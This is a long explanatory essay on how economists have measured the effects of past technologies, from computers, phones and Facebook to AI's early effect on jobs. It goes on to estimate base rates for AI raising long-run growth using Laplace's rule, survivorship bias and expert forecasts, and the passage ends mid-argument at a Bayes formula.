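In 1993 the economist Alan Krueger found that American workers who used a computer on the job earned 10% to 15% more than otherwise similar workers who didn't. This premium may not reflect the value of computer skills to employers. Four years later, John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found a similar premium in Germany, but they also found large premiums for using a pencil, a calculator or a telephone, and for working sitting down.

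Giving a bricklayer pencils would not raise his pay by 10%. People who use pencils at work mostly have office jobs, and office workers tend to have other qualities that employers pay for and surveys don't record. The same could be true of people who use computers. In a later round of the German survey, from 1998–99, pencil users no longer earned a premium but computer users still did, so computers may have raised some people's pay. But firms may also have given computers to the workers they already valued most. Comparisons between AI users and other workers have the same weakness, because AI use varies so much between occupations.

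*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) argued that computers replace workers in tasks that follow explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, and complement workers who solve unfamiliar problems or handle complex communication. As this predicts, industries that computerised more shifted further away from routine tasks. The shift also appears among workers with the same level of education and within single occupations.

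An earlier version of the paper estimates that the shift in tasks explains 30% to 40% of the growth in demand for college graduates, relative to other workers, between 1970 and 1998. Autor and colleagues also found that more than half of the computer's effect on demand came from changes within occupations that kept the same name. A secretary in 1998 did different work from a secretary in 1970, so a study that only counted secretaries would have missed most of the effect.

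Graduates gained from this, and people in mainly routine jobs lost. The evidence is better than Krueger's, because a hidden difference between office workers and bricklayers would not explain why routine tasks declined within the same occupation. But firms chose when to buy computers, so a company under pressure to cut clerical costs might have bought them and also dismissed clerks it would have dismissed anyway.

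### Mobile phones and the price of sardines

The clearest evidence comes from technologies that reached similar places at different times, because the places still waiting show roughly what would have happened without the technology. *The Digital Provide* (Jensen, 2007) used this approach to study fishermen in Kerala, a state in southern India. Fishermen at sea could not find out prices onshore and had time to visit only one market a day, so nearly all sold at the nearest beach. On 14 January 1997, eleven boats at Badagara found no buyers and dumped their sardines in the sea. At two beaches within 15 kilometres, where the price was nearly 10 rupees a kilogram, 27 buyers were about to go home without fish.

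Mobile phone service reached the coast around Kozhikode that month, Kannur in July 1998 and Kasaragod in May 2000. Jensen surveyed 300 fishing crews at 15 beach markets every week from 1996 to 2001. The table shows the average gap between the highest and lowest price in each region, in rupees per kilogram.

| Region | Before any region had phones | When only Kozhikode had phones | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
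| Kozhikode | 7.60 | 1.86 | −5.74 |
| Kannur | 8.19 | 7.30 | −0.89 |
| Kasaragod | 8.24 | 7.27 | −0.97 |

The gap also narrowed slightly where nobody had service yet, so phones can't take credit for the whole 5.74 rupees. Subtracting the change in Kannur leaves 4.85. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

Effect = (change where the technology arrived) − (change where it had not yet arrived)

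The comparison works only if both places would have changed by the same amount without the technology. That is easy to believe in Kerala, because prices converged in each of three regions soon after phones arrived there, and not before. Any other cause would have to have reached the three regions on the same schedule as phones.

Before phones arrived, between 5% and 8% of crews could not sell their catch on an average day. Afterwards, this fell to zero, fishermen's profits rose by 8% and consumers paid 4% less. The owners of the largest boats bought phones first, but crews without phones gained too, because the boats with phones sold elsewhere on days when the local catch was large.

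Learning of a better price down the coast does not help fishers who have borrowed from a buyer and must sell their catch to that buyer in return. For *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists*, Srinivasan and Burrell (2015) went back to northern Kerala in 2012 and interviewed 80 people in the fish trade. They saw no reason to doubt Jensen's main result, but they argue that the region was a special case because fishers' cooperatives and government-run societies had invested in boats and organised auctions, which weakened the buyers who used to control the trade. Aid agencies that took Kerala as proof that price information works everywhere were therefore copying only part of what had made it work there.

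### Fast internet and jobs in Africa

The economists Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen applied the same method to a much larger area. Ten undersea cables reached Africa between 2009 and 2012 and brought much faster internet to places connected to each country's fibre network. Hjort and Poulsen compared people living within about 560 metres of a fibre line with people up to 11 kilometres away, before and after the cables arrived. Fast internet seemed to raise the share of people with a job by 2.2 to 7.7 percentage points, depending on the survey. Most of the new jobs were in skilled occupations, but employment rose about as much among people with little schooling as among people with more.

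The result depends heavily on the 560 metres. Roodman (2024), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, points out that this distance has no clear technical basis. In 2012 Africa had 51 million wireless broadband subscriptions and only 2 million wired ones, and a mobile signal reaches much further than 560 metres. Some of the surveys recorded people's locations only to the nearest town, and one blurred them by a kilometre or more to protect privacy. In another, the areas classed as connected had worse 3G coverage than those classed as unconnected.

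Roodman corrected some locations and drew wider zones that matched actual coverage much better. The average effect on employment then fell from 3.6 points to about half a point, with a standard error of 0.7. An estimate smaller than twice its standard error could easily be due to chance, so the true effect could be zero, or a gain of a point or more. Hjort and Poulsen had also found that connected areas became brighter at night, a common sign of economic growth, but the increase seems to come mainly from a change of satellite between 2009 and 2010.

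Roodman's zones seem clearly better, because they identify the places that actually got faster internet. Difference-in-differences can't correct for misclassifying who received the technology, so this study is no longer good evidence that fast internet created jobs in Africa, although it may still have done so.

### Mobile internet and trust in government

Third-generation mobile networks, or 3G, were the first that let people browse the web freely and watch videos on a phone. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) compared regions that got 3G earlier with those that got it later, using surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. In an average region, 39% of the population gained access over the decade, which lowered the share of people with confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%.

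If only the people who gained access changed their minds, the 2.5-point overall fall implies a fall of about 6 points among them (2.5 divided by 0.39). But they probably told their neighbours what they had seen, so the fall among new users could be smaller.

Phone companies might have expanded 3G fastest in regions where people were losing confidence in the government for other reasons. Guriev and colleagues partly addressed this by using lightning to predict how fast each region got 3G. Frequent strikes damage equipment and slow the spread of mobile networks, but have no obvious connection with opinions of the government. The results held with this method. The researchers also checked confidence in the local police, which mobile internet should not affect, and found no change, presumably because people can see for themselves how the police behave. The older 2G networks, which could handle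 little more than calls and texts, did not reduce approval of the government either.

It is less clear whether the loss of confidence was bad. 3G reduced approval only in countries that did not censor the internet, and reduced it more where the government controlled newspapers and television. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, approval went up. When officials were caught in corruption, people in regions with 3G were more likely to hear about it. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from voters learning true things about their governments.

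Better information doesn't explain the results of European elections, though. Guriev and colleagues studied 102 elections in 33 countries and found that the spread of 3G cut the vote share of governing parties by 4.7 points and raised that of right-wing populists by 4.6 points and left-wing populists by 3.6. Non-populist opposition parties gained nothing. If voters had only been learning that their governments were corrupt, we would expect some of them to have switched to non-populist opposition parties.

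### Facebook and students' mental health

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, spread from college to college, and admitted the general public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) matched its arrival dates at 775 American colleges with a long-running survey of students' health. After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations. This is about 22% of the effect of losing a job, and is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%.

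The harm was greatest among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics already put them at higher risk. It was also greater for students who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority, which suggests that they were comparing their own social lives with what they saw online. This study has the advantage that Facebook reached a whole campus at once. Experiments that pay a few people to quit measure something different, because their friends stay on the platform.

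The comparison between colleges is the weak point. Dean Eckles, a social scientist who has worked for Facebook, notes in *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) that the first colleges to get Facebook were elite universities such as Harvard, while the last included many community colleges. Students in the first group had worse mental health even before Facebook, by about as much as Facebook's estimated effect. The method assumes that mental health at Harvard and at a community college would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 with a standard error of 0.040, so the remaining effect could be due to chance.

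Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the first group could make the estimate too low, because those students had used Facebook the longest and some of the results suggest that the harm grows with longer use. In a second test, they compared students at the same college who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time, which avoids comparing Harvard with community colleges. Together the two tests make a small harmful effect more likely than not. But the Facebook of 2004 had no news feed and little photo sharing, so the size of its effect is a poor guide to the effects of Instagram or TikTok today.

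Braghieri and colleagues also calculate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades. This figure deserves much less confidence than the 2-point estimate, because it depends on what they call relatively strong assumptions and applies an estimate from two and a half years to a twenty-year period.

### The dispute over adolescents and smartphones

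The case against giving children smartphones relies mostly on studies that follow large groups of children over time. *Something Grim Is Happening to Kids Who Got Cell Phones Early* (Landymore, 2025) reports on a study of more than 10,000 American children, in which those with a smartphone by the age of 12 had higher risks of depression, obesity and poor sleep. *Smartphone ownership at age 12 linked to higher risk of eating disorder* (Dolan, 2026) describes a newer study of nearly 9,000 young Americans. Those who owned a smartphone at 12 were more likely to have symptoms of eating disorders, both then and two years later.

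These studies can suffer from the pencil problem, because parents who give a ten-year-old a smartphone may differ from other parents in how much they work, how strict they are about bedtime, or whether they live together. The strongest result Landymore reports partly addresses this. Among children who had no phone at 12, those who got one during the next year had worse mental health and sleep at 13 than those who still had none. This makes long-standing differences between families a less likely explanation, although parents might buy a phone because something has changed, such as a divorce or a new school.

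Sceptics say the effect is too small to deserve so much attention. *Blaming the phone won't save our kids* (Tomlinson, 2026) opposes the growing demand for social media bans, arguing that screen time explains only a tiny fraction of how adolescents fare. *Supporting children's mental health in the smartphone era* (Schnellmann, 2026) accepts that children need more protection online, but argues that phones and social media are not the most important influences on mental health.

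Both sides can be right, because they are describing different quantities. Suppose half of a group of students use a platform that worsens mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, as Facebook seems to have done. The platform then explains 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.085², or about 0.2%, of the variation in mental health between students. A sceptic could fairly call that a tiny fraction. Yet the same effect adds two cases of depression for every hundred users, which would be a very large number of people in a country with tens of millions of adolescents. Restricting phones can therefore be worthwhile, if it works, even if family, poverty and genes matter far more.

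The evidence on adolescents is therefore weaker than the evidence on college students, but it also suggests harm. Modest harm to some children, mostly through lost sleep and comparison with others, seems more likely than either no effect or the catastrophe some headlines describe.

### AI and jobs so far

The best evidence that AI has barely affected pay comes from Denmark. In 2025 Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI is well suited to, such as software development and customer support, to official records of earnings and hours. They compared how earnings and hours changed after chatbots arrived for workers whose employers encouraged using them and workers whose employers didn't. They found no effect on either in any of the occupations, and could rule out average changes of more than about 2%.

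Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in US payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall. The comparison accounts for anything that affected a whole firm, such as a drop in its sales, but can't fully account for things that affected only certain jobs. For example, technology companies hired many junior programmers in 2021 and then stopped when interest rates rose, at about the time ChatGPT came out.

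The two results are compatible. A company that uses AI instead of hiring graduates can leave the pay and hours of its existing staff unchanged, so a study focused on people who already have jobs may find no effect. The people harmed would be those the company never hired, who don't appear in its records.

Esposito and Zhang looked for a historical precedent in the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, new American firms added 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net total of about a million a year. But a firm can't lose jobs in the year it first hires anyone, so this comparison favors new firms in almost any period. A better test is whether the pattern was stronger in industries that were more exposed to automation, judging by patents from the 1980s. The table shows how much employment in an industry with exposure one standard deviation above average differed from the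 average, as a percentage of the industry's total employment in 1978.

| | By 1982 | By 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms founded before 1977 | −4.95 (standard error 1.84) | −9.39 (6.57) |
| Firms founded later | +0.82 (1.28) | +5.94 (7.17) |

Only the first figure is clearly different from zero. By 1982, established firms in exposed industries had lost jobs, and new firms had not yet made up the loss. New firms may have made up much of it by 1998, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. The early loss could also have come from the deep US recession of 1981–82, which may have hit the same industries hardest.

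Evidence on new kinds of work doesn't settle the timing either. Esposito and Zhang calculate that job titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8% of work in 1990, and those added during the 1990s for 11.4% in 2000. This fits the idea that computers destroyed old jobs first and created new ones later. But they cite a study by Jeffrey Lin that used different lists of titles and found that the share of new work fell from 8.2% in 1990 to 4.4% in 2000.

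For AI, they examined jobs gained and lost at American workplaces through the first quarter of 2026 and found no difference between industries with more and less exposure to language models. This doesn't contradict the 16% fall among workers aged 22 to 25. If those workers make up a tenth of an industry's staff, the fall cuts its employment by only 1.6%, and by less if the industry hires older people instead. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden improvement in AI cuts paid hours by 4.6%, but the same improvement spread over seven years causes a dip of only a quarter of a percent. An effect that small wouldn't show up in their data, and they acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect.

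The clearest sign that AI may be creating jobs is in business registrations. Recent studies that Esposito and Zhang cite find 10% to 20% more new businesses in industries where AI can do much of the work of starting one. But many new businesses never hire anybody, so these findings don't show that AI has created jobs.

### Sign, size and speed

The table compares these effects. The last column shows the number of years from the arrival of the technology (or, for 3G, from the start of the data) to the first published estimate.

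| Technology | Effect | Who gained or lost | Years to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 30–40% of the shift in demand towards graduates | Graduates gained, routine workers lost | About 20 |
| Mobile phones in Kerala | Profits up 8%, prices down 4% | Fishermen and consumers gained | 10 |
| Fast internet in Africa | Employment up about 0.5 points, possibly zero | Unclear | 10, then 5 more to correct |
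| 3G | Confidence in government down 2.5 points | Populists gained, governing parties lost | 11 |
| Facebook at colleges | Depression up 2 points | Students already at risk lost most | 18 |
| AI | Employment of exposed young workers down 16%, cause disputed | Young people looking for work lost | 3 |

The effect of phones in Kerala is the most convincing, and the only one that benefited everybody the study measured. It is also the narrowest, since it concerned one kind of fish on one stretch of coast. The effects on politics and mental health are small for each person but cover far more people. The same technology can also both help and harm, since phones can help fishermen find buyers but can also keep teenagers awake.

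Researchers found a possible effect of AI on jobs much sooner because they were looking for one and because payroll companies now record millions of workers every month. There are no equivalent records for mental health or politics. Facebook had probably affected students within a few terms of its arrival, but the effect was not estimated until 2022. ChatGPT came out four years ago, so we would expect to have no settled estimate of AI's effect on trust or depression yet, whether that effect is large or small.

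### Why a single score needs value judgements

These effects are measured in different units. No statistical method can convert a case of depression into a percentage point of employment, so someone has to decide how much each is worth. Braghieri and colleagues note that their result doesn't show social media to be harmful overall, because a full account would also include benefits such as keeping in touch with distant friends and family.

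A rough calculation shows how much depends on the choice. In the real-money experiments, Facebook was worth about $453 a year to a typical user, or $45,300 for a hundred students, but those students would also have two extra cases of depression. A hypothetical music service, by comparison, is worth $200 a year to each student and has no effect on mental health. If a year in full health is valued at $100,000, one person might think depression takes away a tenth of that, or $10,000, while another might think it takes away 40%, or $40,000. Neither view is unreasonable, since depression ranges from mild to disabling.

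| Per hundred students, per year | Facebook | Music service |
|---|---|---|
| Value to users | $45,300 | $20,000 |
| Extra cases of depression | 2 | 0 |
| Net value if a case costs $10,000 | $25,300 | $20,000 |
| Net value if a case costs $40,000 | −$34,700 | $20,000 |

The two people agree on every fact in the table, but the first ranks Facebook above the music service, while the second ranks it below and would rather Facebook didn't exist.

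The figures in the table are less certain than they look. The $453 comes from ordinary Facebook users in 2017, and the depression figure comes from students in 2004 to 2006. The $453 also assumes that everyone else stays on Facebook, so it would miss a trap like the one the campus experiment found with TikTok. Users may have already subtracted some of the harm when they named their price, in which case the calculation counts that harm twice. A total in dollars also gives more weight to the rich, because the amount people ask for to give something up depends partly on how much money they have.

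People can disagree even about whether the 2.5-point change in trust in government is a benefit or a harm of mobile internet. Someone who thinks voters should know about corruption will count it as a benefit, while someone who worries more about populist parties will count it as a harm, so no single price per point can satisfy them both.

An analyst can at least publish the value at which the order changes, as with the weights in a panel's ranking. For Facebook and the music service, that value is $12,650 per case of depression. Anyone who thinks a year of depression is worse than losing $12,650 should rank the music service first.

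## Deriving base rates for AI from the historical record

Most of AI's effects on society will take years to measure. Until then, forecasters can take a base rate from earlier technologies. The set of past cases behind it is the reference class. Working out a base rate for AI takes five steps:

1. State the outcome precisely enough for somebody to check it later.
2. Choose the reference class.
3. Count the cases and the successes.
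4. Correct for selection, because failures tend to drop out of the record.
5. Adjust for what is already known about AI.

Counting is the easy part. There are so few general-purpose technologies that the first two steps largely determine the answer.

### Three questions that people merge

"How often does a technology like AI come along and transform the economy?" sounds like one question, but it combines three.

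Ten of the 16 general-purpose technologies on the list that Baily and colleagues use date from after 1700, or about one every thirty years, and six of those ten first had an impact in the twentieth century. Since people domesticated plants, the average has been one every six or seven centuries, but that average is useless for forecasting because invention has sped up so much. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, faced this problem in a 2021 report on when AI might match people at almost all cognitive work. On one set of assumptions, treating every year since 5000 BC as an equally good chance to invent such an AI gave a probability of 0.22% by 2036. Giving more weight to years with more people or faster growth raised the probability to between 4% and 5%.

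An investor in quantum computers needs to know how often promising candidates become general-purpose technologies. This base rate matters less for AI than it did ten years ago, because AI already seems to meet the three criteria.

One question is how often a general-purpose technology raises the long-run growth rate. Whether AI will do so is still open, and forecasts of an economic transformation depend on it. The answers to the three questions can be very different. Six general-purpose technologies arrived in the twentieth century, and possibly none of them raised long-run growth.

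### A century and a half of 2% growth

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) points out in *AI and Economic Growth* that electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors, the internet and the smartphone all spread during that time without moving the economy far from that trend. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. On the blog Conversable Economist (2026), the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* asks whether anyone who knew in 1970 that this increase was coming would have predicted ordinary growth for the next fifty years.

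The qualifier "long-run" is needed because growth has sped up for several years at a time, as it did after 1995. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) attributes cycles in growth to the emergence, full use and exhaustion of general-purpose technologies. It puts American labour productivity growth at 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% since. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites a finding by Jovanovic and Rousseau that growth was slower after electricity and information technology arrived than in the decades just before.

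The two technologies count as successes if success means one unusually good decade, but not if it means a lasting rise in the growth rate, which is the outcome to count here.

### Laplace's rule

Seven of the 16 technologies on the list had their first impact after about 1870: the internal combustion engine, electricity, the motor vehicle, mass production, lean production, the computer and the internet. None of them raised the trend. Dividing successes by cases gives a base rate of 0%, but seven cases are far too few to justify that estimate.

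The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a better estimate, the rule of succession:

Chance of success next time = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

Laplace started by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, then updated on the record. This gives the same estimate as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. With zero successes in seven cases, the estimate is one in nine, or 11%.

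We can shorten the list by merging related technologies. Electricity made mass production possible, car makers developed lean production and depended on the engine, and the internet connects computers. That leaves three cases and no successes, which gives an estimated base rate of one in five.

Steam is another choice. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) repeats a statement by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek that the Industrial Revolution raised world growth from near zero to over 2% a year. If steam is credited with that increase, the success rate is one in eight.

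| Reference class | Successes | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| The longest list, with steam the only success | 1 in 24 | 1/13 (8%) |
| Seven since 1870, plus steam as a failure | 0 in 8 | 1/10 (10%) |
| Seven since 1870 | 0 in 7 | 1/9 (11%) |
| Seven since 1870, merged into three | 0 in 3 | 1/5 (20%) |
| Seven since 1870, plus steam as a success | 1 in 8 | 1/5 (20%) |
| Five examples given by Zeytoon-Nejad, with steam the only success | 1 in 5 | 2/7 (29%) |
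| The merged three, plus steam as a success | 1 in 4 | 1/3 (33%) |

The highest estimate is four times the lowest, and people could reach either one without disagreeing about the facts of economic history. Merging seven cases into three nearly doubles the estimate, because three failures are weaker evidence than seven. Merging still seems right, because the engine and the car were not really separate tests of whether technology can raise growth. Counting steam as a success is harder to defend. Crafts found that steam contributed almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830, so the growth of those years must have had other causes.

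### The assumption built into the rule

Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success before there are any observations, which Open Philanthropy regards as the rule's main fault. Applied to the 64 years of AI research up to 2020, the rule gave a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2036. Changing the first-year chance from 1 in 2 to 1 in 300 cut that estimate to 4% with the same evidence.

For the growth question, a starting chance *f* changes the formula to:

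Chance of success next time = (successes + 1) / (cases + 1/*f*)

With *f* at one half, this is Laplace's rule again.

| Record | Starting chance 50% | Starting chance 10% | Starting chance 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in seven | 11% | 6% | 2% |
| None in three | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| One in eight | 20% | 11% | 3% |

The starting chance matters more than the reference class here. Epoch AI's *A Time-Invariant Version of Laplace's Rule* warns that the rule does particularly badly when there is reason to expect success to take a long time and the record is still short. This seems to be the case for lasting changes in the growth rate, so the figures in the first column are probably too high.

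Counting years instead of technologies avoids the argument about which technologies belong on the list. The American growth trend has not risen in 150 years, so Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 152 chance of a rise in the next year and about a 12% chance in the next twenty years. Counting in decades gives 11% for the same twenty years, and starting in 1770, with the Industrial Revolution as one success in 25 decades, gives 14%. These figures cover a rise in growth for any reason, so the chance of one caused by AI should be a little smaller. They also assume that a rise is as likely in future decades as in the average decade since the count began.

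Before considering anything particular to AI, a base rate of about 10% seems reasonable for a lasting rise in growth, though anything from 5% to 20% is defensible.

### If growth would otherwise have fallen

The record means something very different if growth would have slowed without these technologies. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, suggests that the great inventions of the past 150 years may have kept growth at 2%. On this view, each big idea brings diminishing returns, and the economy needs the next one to keep growing at that rate.

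*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites some evidence for this, an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If so, the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep producing ideas at the same rate. Growth would have fallen if nothing had offset this decline, but hiring more researchers offset some of it, so the new technologies were not solely responsible for sustaining growth.

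If all seven technologies raised growth above what it would have been without them, the record is seven in seven, and Laplace's rule gives 8/9 instead of 1/9. Fogel faced the same counterfactual problem with railways, but it is harder here because nobody can price the alternative to electricity.

Which version to use depends on the decision. A finance ministry forecasting tax revenue needs the growth rate itself, so it should use the low figure. Someone deciding whether AI is worth having should consider the difference it makes, which could be large even if growth stays at 2%.

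Jones doesn't treat the flat trend as a forecast. In the essay's abstract, Jones calls faster growth "distinctly possible" because AI can automate thinking.

### Candidates that fell short

Lists of general-purpose technologies include only the candidates that succeeded. The success rate in such a list is therefore always 100%, and using it to estimate a new candidate's chances is an error known as survivorship bias.

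Nuclear power was once a strong candidate for a general-purpose technology. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000 reactors to be running in the United States by 2000. That year there were 104, which supplied a fifth of the country's electricity. The technology worked, but reactors became more expensive to build as the industry gained experience, whereas a general-purpose technology is supposed to get cheaper. Reactors also mostly produced electricity, which coal and gas plants could supply too.

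Blockchain fell short in a different way. In 2015 the World Economic Forum surveyed about 800 executives and experts, and 58% expected 10% of world GDP to be stored on blockchains by 2025. At the end of 2025 all cryptocurrencies were worth about $3 trillion, or less than 3% of world GDP. Even this share overstates the technology's importance, since much of the value reflects the price at which buyers hope to sell later.

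Correcting for survivorship bias requires lists that people wrote before they knew the outcome. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had experts check the list in 2002, and they judged fewer than half of the forecasts correct and on time. Most of the hundred were much more modest than electricity, so the share of candidates that become general-purpose technologies must be even lower. Nobody seems to have compiled a list that could be used to estimate that share.

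Survivorship bias has less effect on the growth question. Adding nuclear power and blockchain to the seven technologies since 1870 changes the record from none in seven to none in nine and lowers the Laplace estimate from 11% to 9%. The two cases are more useful for judging how AI might disappoint. About a quarter of American firms use AI, so it has already passed the point where blockchain failed. Nuclear power is the more worrying precedent, since its costs became a problem after utilities had adopted it.

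### Borrowing the size of earlier waves

A base rate can also be a size instead of a frequency. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, estimate AI's contribution to productivity growth by assuming it will match that of one of two earlier technological waves. The table shows annual growth in labour productivity.

| | Before the wave | During | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Europe | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–1932) | 1.4% (1933–1938) | 1.3 points |
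| Computing, United States | 1.4% (1984–1995) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–2017) | 0.8 points |

They conclude that AI should add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points a year for a decade from 2024. The gain then stops because the whole economy will have adopted AI. Even the top of this range would therefore count as a failure in the Laplace calculation.

The estimate assumes there will be a wave and that its years of fastest productivity growth have just begun. Aghion and Bunel get the timing from electricity, which took about thirty years to raise productivity, and count thirty years from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent. Counting from the release of ChatGPT would put the start of the wave in 2052.

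Aghion and Bunel also measure each wave over its best years, which introduces survivorship bias in the choice of periods as well as technologies. Averaging the years during and after each wave reduces the rise to about 0.7 points for electricity and 0.25 points for computing. These figures may be too low, because the later periods include the Depression and the 2008 financial crisis. But the gains in the best years also had other causes. Aghion and Bunel leave out 1914 to 1920 to reduce this problem, but Europe was still recovering from the First World War in 1921.

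As a check, they make a second estimate that doesn't use history at all. It multiplies four numbers:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could affect | 0.60 |
| Share of those where using it would be profitable | 0.50 |
| Average saving in labour costs | 0.40 |
| Labour's share of the value of the work | 0.57 |

The product is 0.068, a gain of about 6.8% in total factor productivity over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. The economist Daron Acemoglu used the same formula with more cautious inputs and got 0.07 points. *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* (2025) lists both estimates beside one of 2.5 from economists at the Bank for International Settlements. INSEAD Knowledge describes a figure of about 0.7 as Aghion's extrapolation from earlier technological revolutions, but in the 2024 paper that number comes from the task formula, so it shouldn't count as historical evidence.

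So far the historical estimate looks high. At 0.8 points a year, AI would have added about 2 points to the level of output per hour since the start of 2024, while Furman estimates that it has added about half a point since 2019. Aghion and Bunel themselves caution that a few large technology firms may have held back growth after 2005 by discouraging new competitors. Those firms grew into their position during the computing wave, but they already dominate the supply of data and computing power for AI.

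### How well people forecast the internet

Forecasts with numbers and dates are better evidence of what people expected than famous wrong predictions are. Articles about forecasting often quote someone from the 1990s who thought the internet would never matter much. People still repeat such quotations because they were so wrong, which makes them a poor sample of opinion at the time.

Some forecasts started from bad data. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies and the US Department of Commerce repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated that traffic was roughly doubling each year. That was still very fast, but companies that planned for the higher figure laid far more cable than anybody needed at the time.

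Forecasts of online shopping correctly predicted growth but expected it too soon. In 1999 the research firm Forrester expected American online retail sales of $184 billion in 2004. The Census Bureau counted about $70 billion that year, and sales didn't pass $184 billion until 2011. Forrester used a broader definition that included travel, so the true delay was somewhat shorter than seven years.

Economists did worse at forecasting growth, erring in both directions. In the mid-1990s the Congressional Budget Office expected the American economy to grow by a little over 2% a year, but it grew by more than 4% a year from 1997 to 2000. Many people then expected the boom to last. In 2002 Oliner and Sichel estimated that labour productivity could keep growing by 2% to 2.75% a year, but it grew by only 1.56% a year from 2004 to 2012. The careful forecasters were extrapolating from recent years, as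 Aghion and Bunel extrapolate from earlier waves.

Predictions about who would benefit were also unreliable. *The Death of Distance*, a 1997 book by the journalist Frances Cairncross, argued that cheap communication would make location matter much less. That was true for email, but firms' advanced uses of the internet clustered in big cities, where the skilled workers were.

In Albright's study, about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computing and communications were correct and on time, far more than in other fields. The study suggests that this was because the cost of computing kept falling at a steady rate. People had much more trouble predicting how society would use computers than what computers would be able to do. If this holds for AI, forecasts of its abilities deserve more trust than forecasts of its effect on growth.

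### Expert forecasts for 2040

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, the level of electricity, 24% to level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11% to level 10, the start of a new epoch. That leaves 30% for level 7 or below. Superforecasters, who have done exceptionally well in past forecasting tournaments, gave almost the same answers, at 34%, 23% and 8.5%, while the public expected AI to have less impact.

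The institute had asked the same question in the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose in all three groups.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About three-quarters of people stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. But opinion gathered around level 8. The share of experts who thought it the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%, and superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8.

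*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that the question "will not be resolved as it is inherently subjective", so nobody will find out who was right. Because the institute could not reward accuracy, it offered prizes for thoughtful explanations. The question is also about "net impact", and two people who expect the same future could choose different levels because they disagree about whether to subtract harms or add them.

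The answers are still useful for comparing groups and following the same people over time. Murphy and colleagues found few differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists across their forecasts, which suggests that people who work in AI do not inflate the results. The gap between experts and the public is larger. In 2025, the experts gave a 63% chance of level 8 or above and the public gave 43%.

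A question that can be scored has its own drawback, because it may not ask directly what forecasters believe. Another item asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the institute first reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. titotal, a blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum, showed why that share can differ from the probability. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and that the panel would call progress rapid 90% of the time if it was and 20% of the time if it wasn't. The chance of the panel saying "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. The institute corrected its wording. titotal suggested asking people directly what they believe and adding separate questions that can be scored.

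One of the panel's testable forecasts about AI ability already looks too low. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year. A model had reached 3.1 hours by the time the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

The experts' forecast of AI use may be about right. They expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, and the share rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. If the share keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will reach between 19% and 23% by the end of 2030, depending on the exact date of the first figure, but it will reach only 12% or 13% if it keeps adding the same number of percentage points. So a forecast of AI's abilities that looks too low is not enough reason to raise every forecast of its impact.

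The experts' 35% for level 9 or above is well over the base rate of about one in ten for a lasting rise in growth. The two outcomes aren't the same, but the Industrial Revolution is one of the survey's examples of level 9 and the only success in the growth record, so the comparison is worth making. Bayes' rule shows how much evidence about AI it would take to get from one to the other:

New odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if AI will raise growth / chance of seeing it if AI won't)

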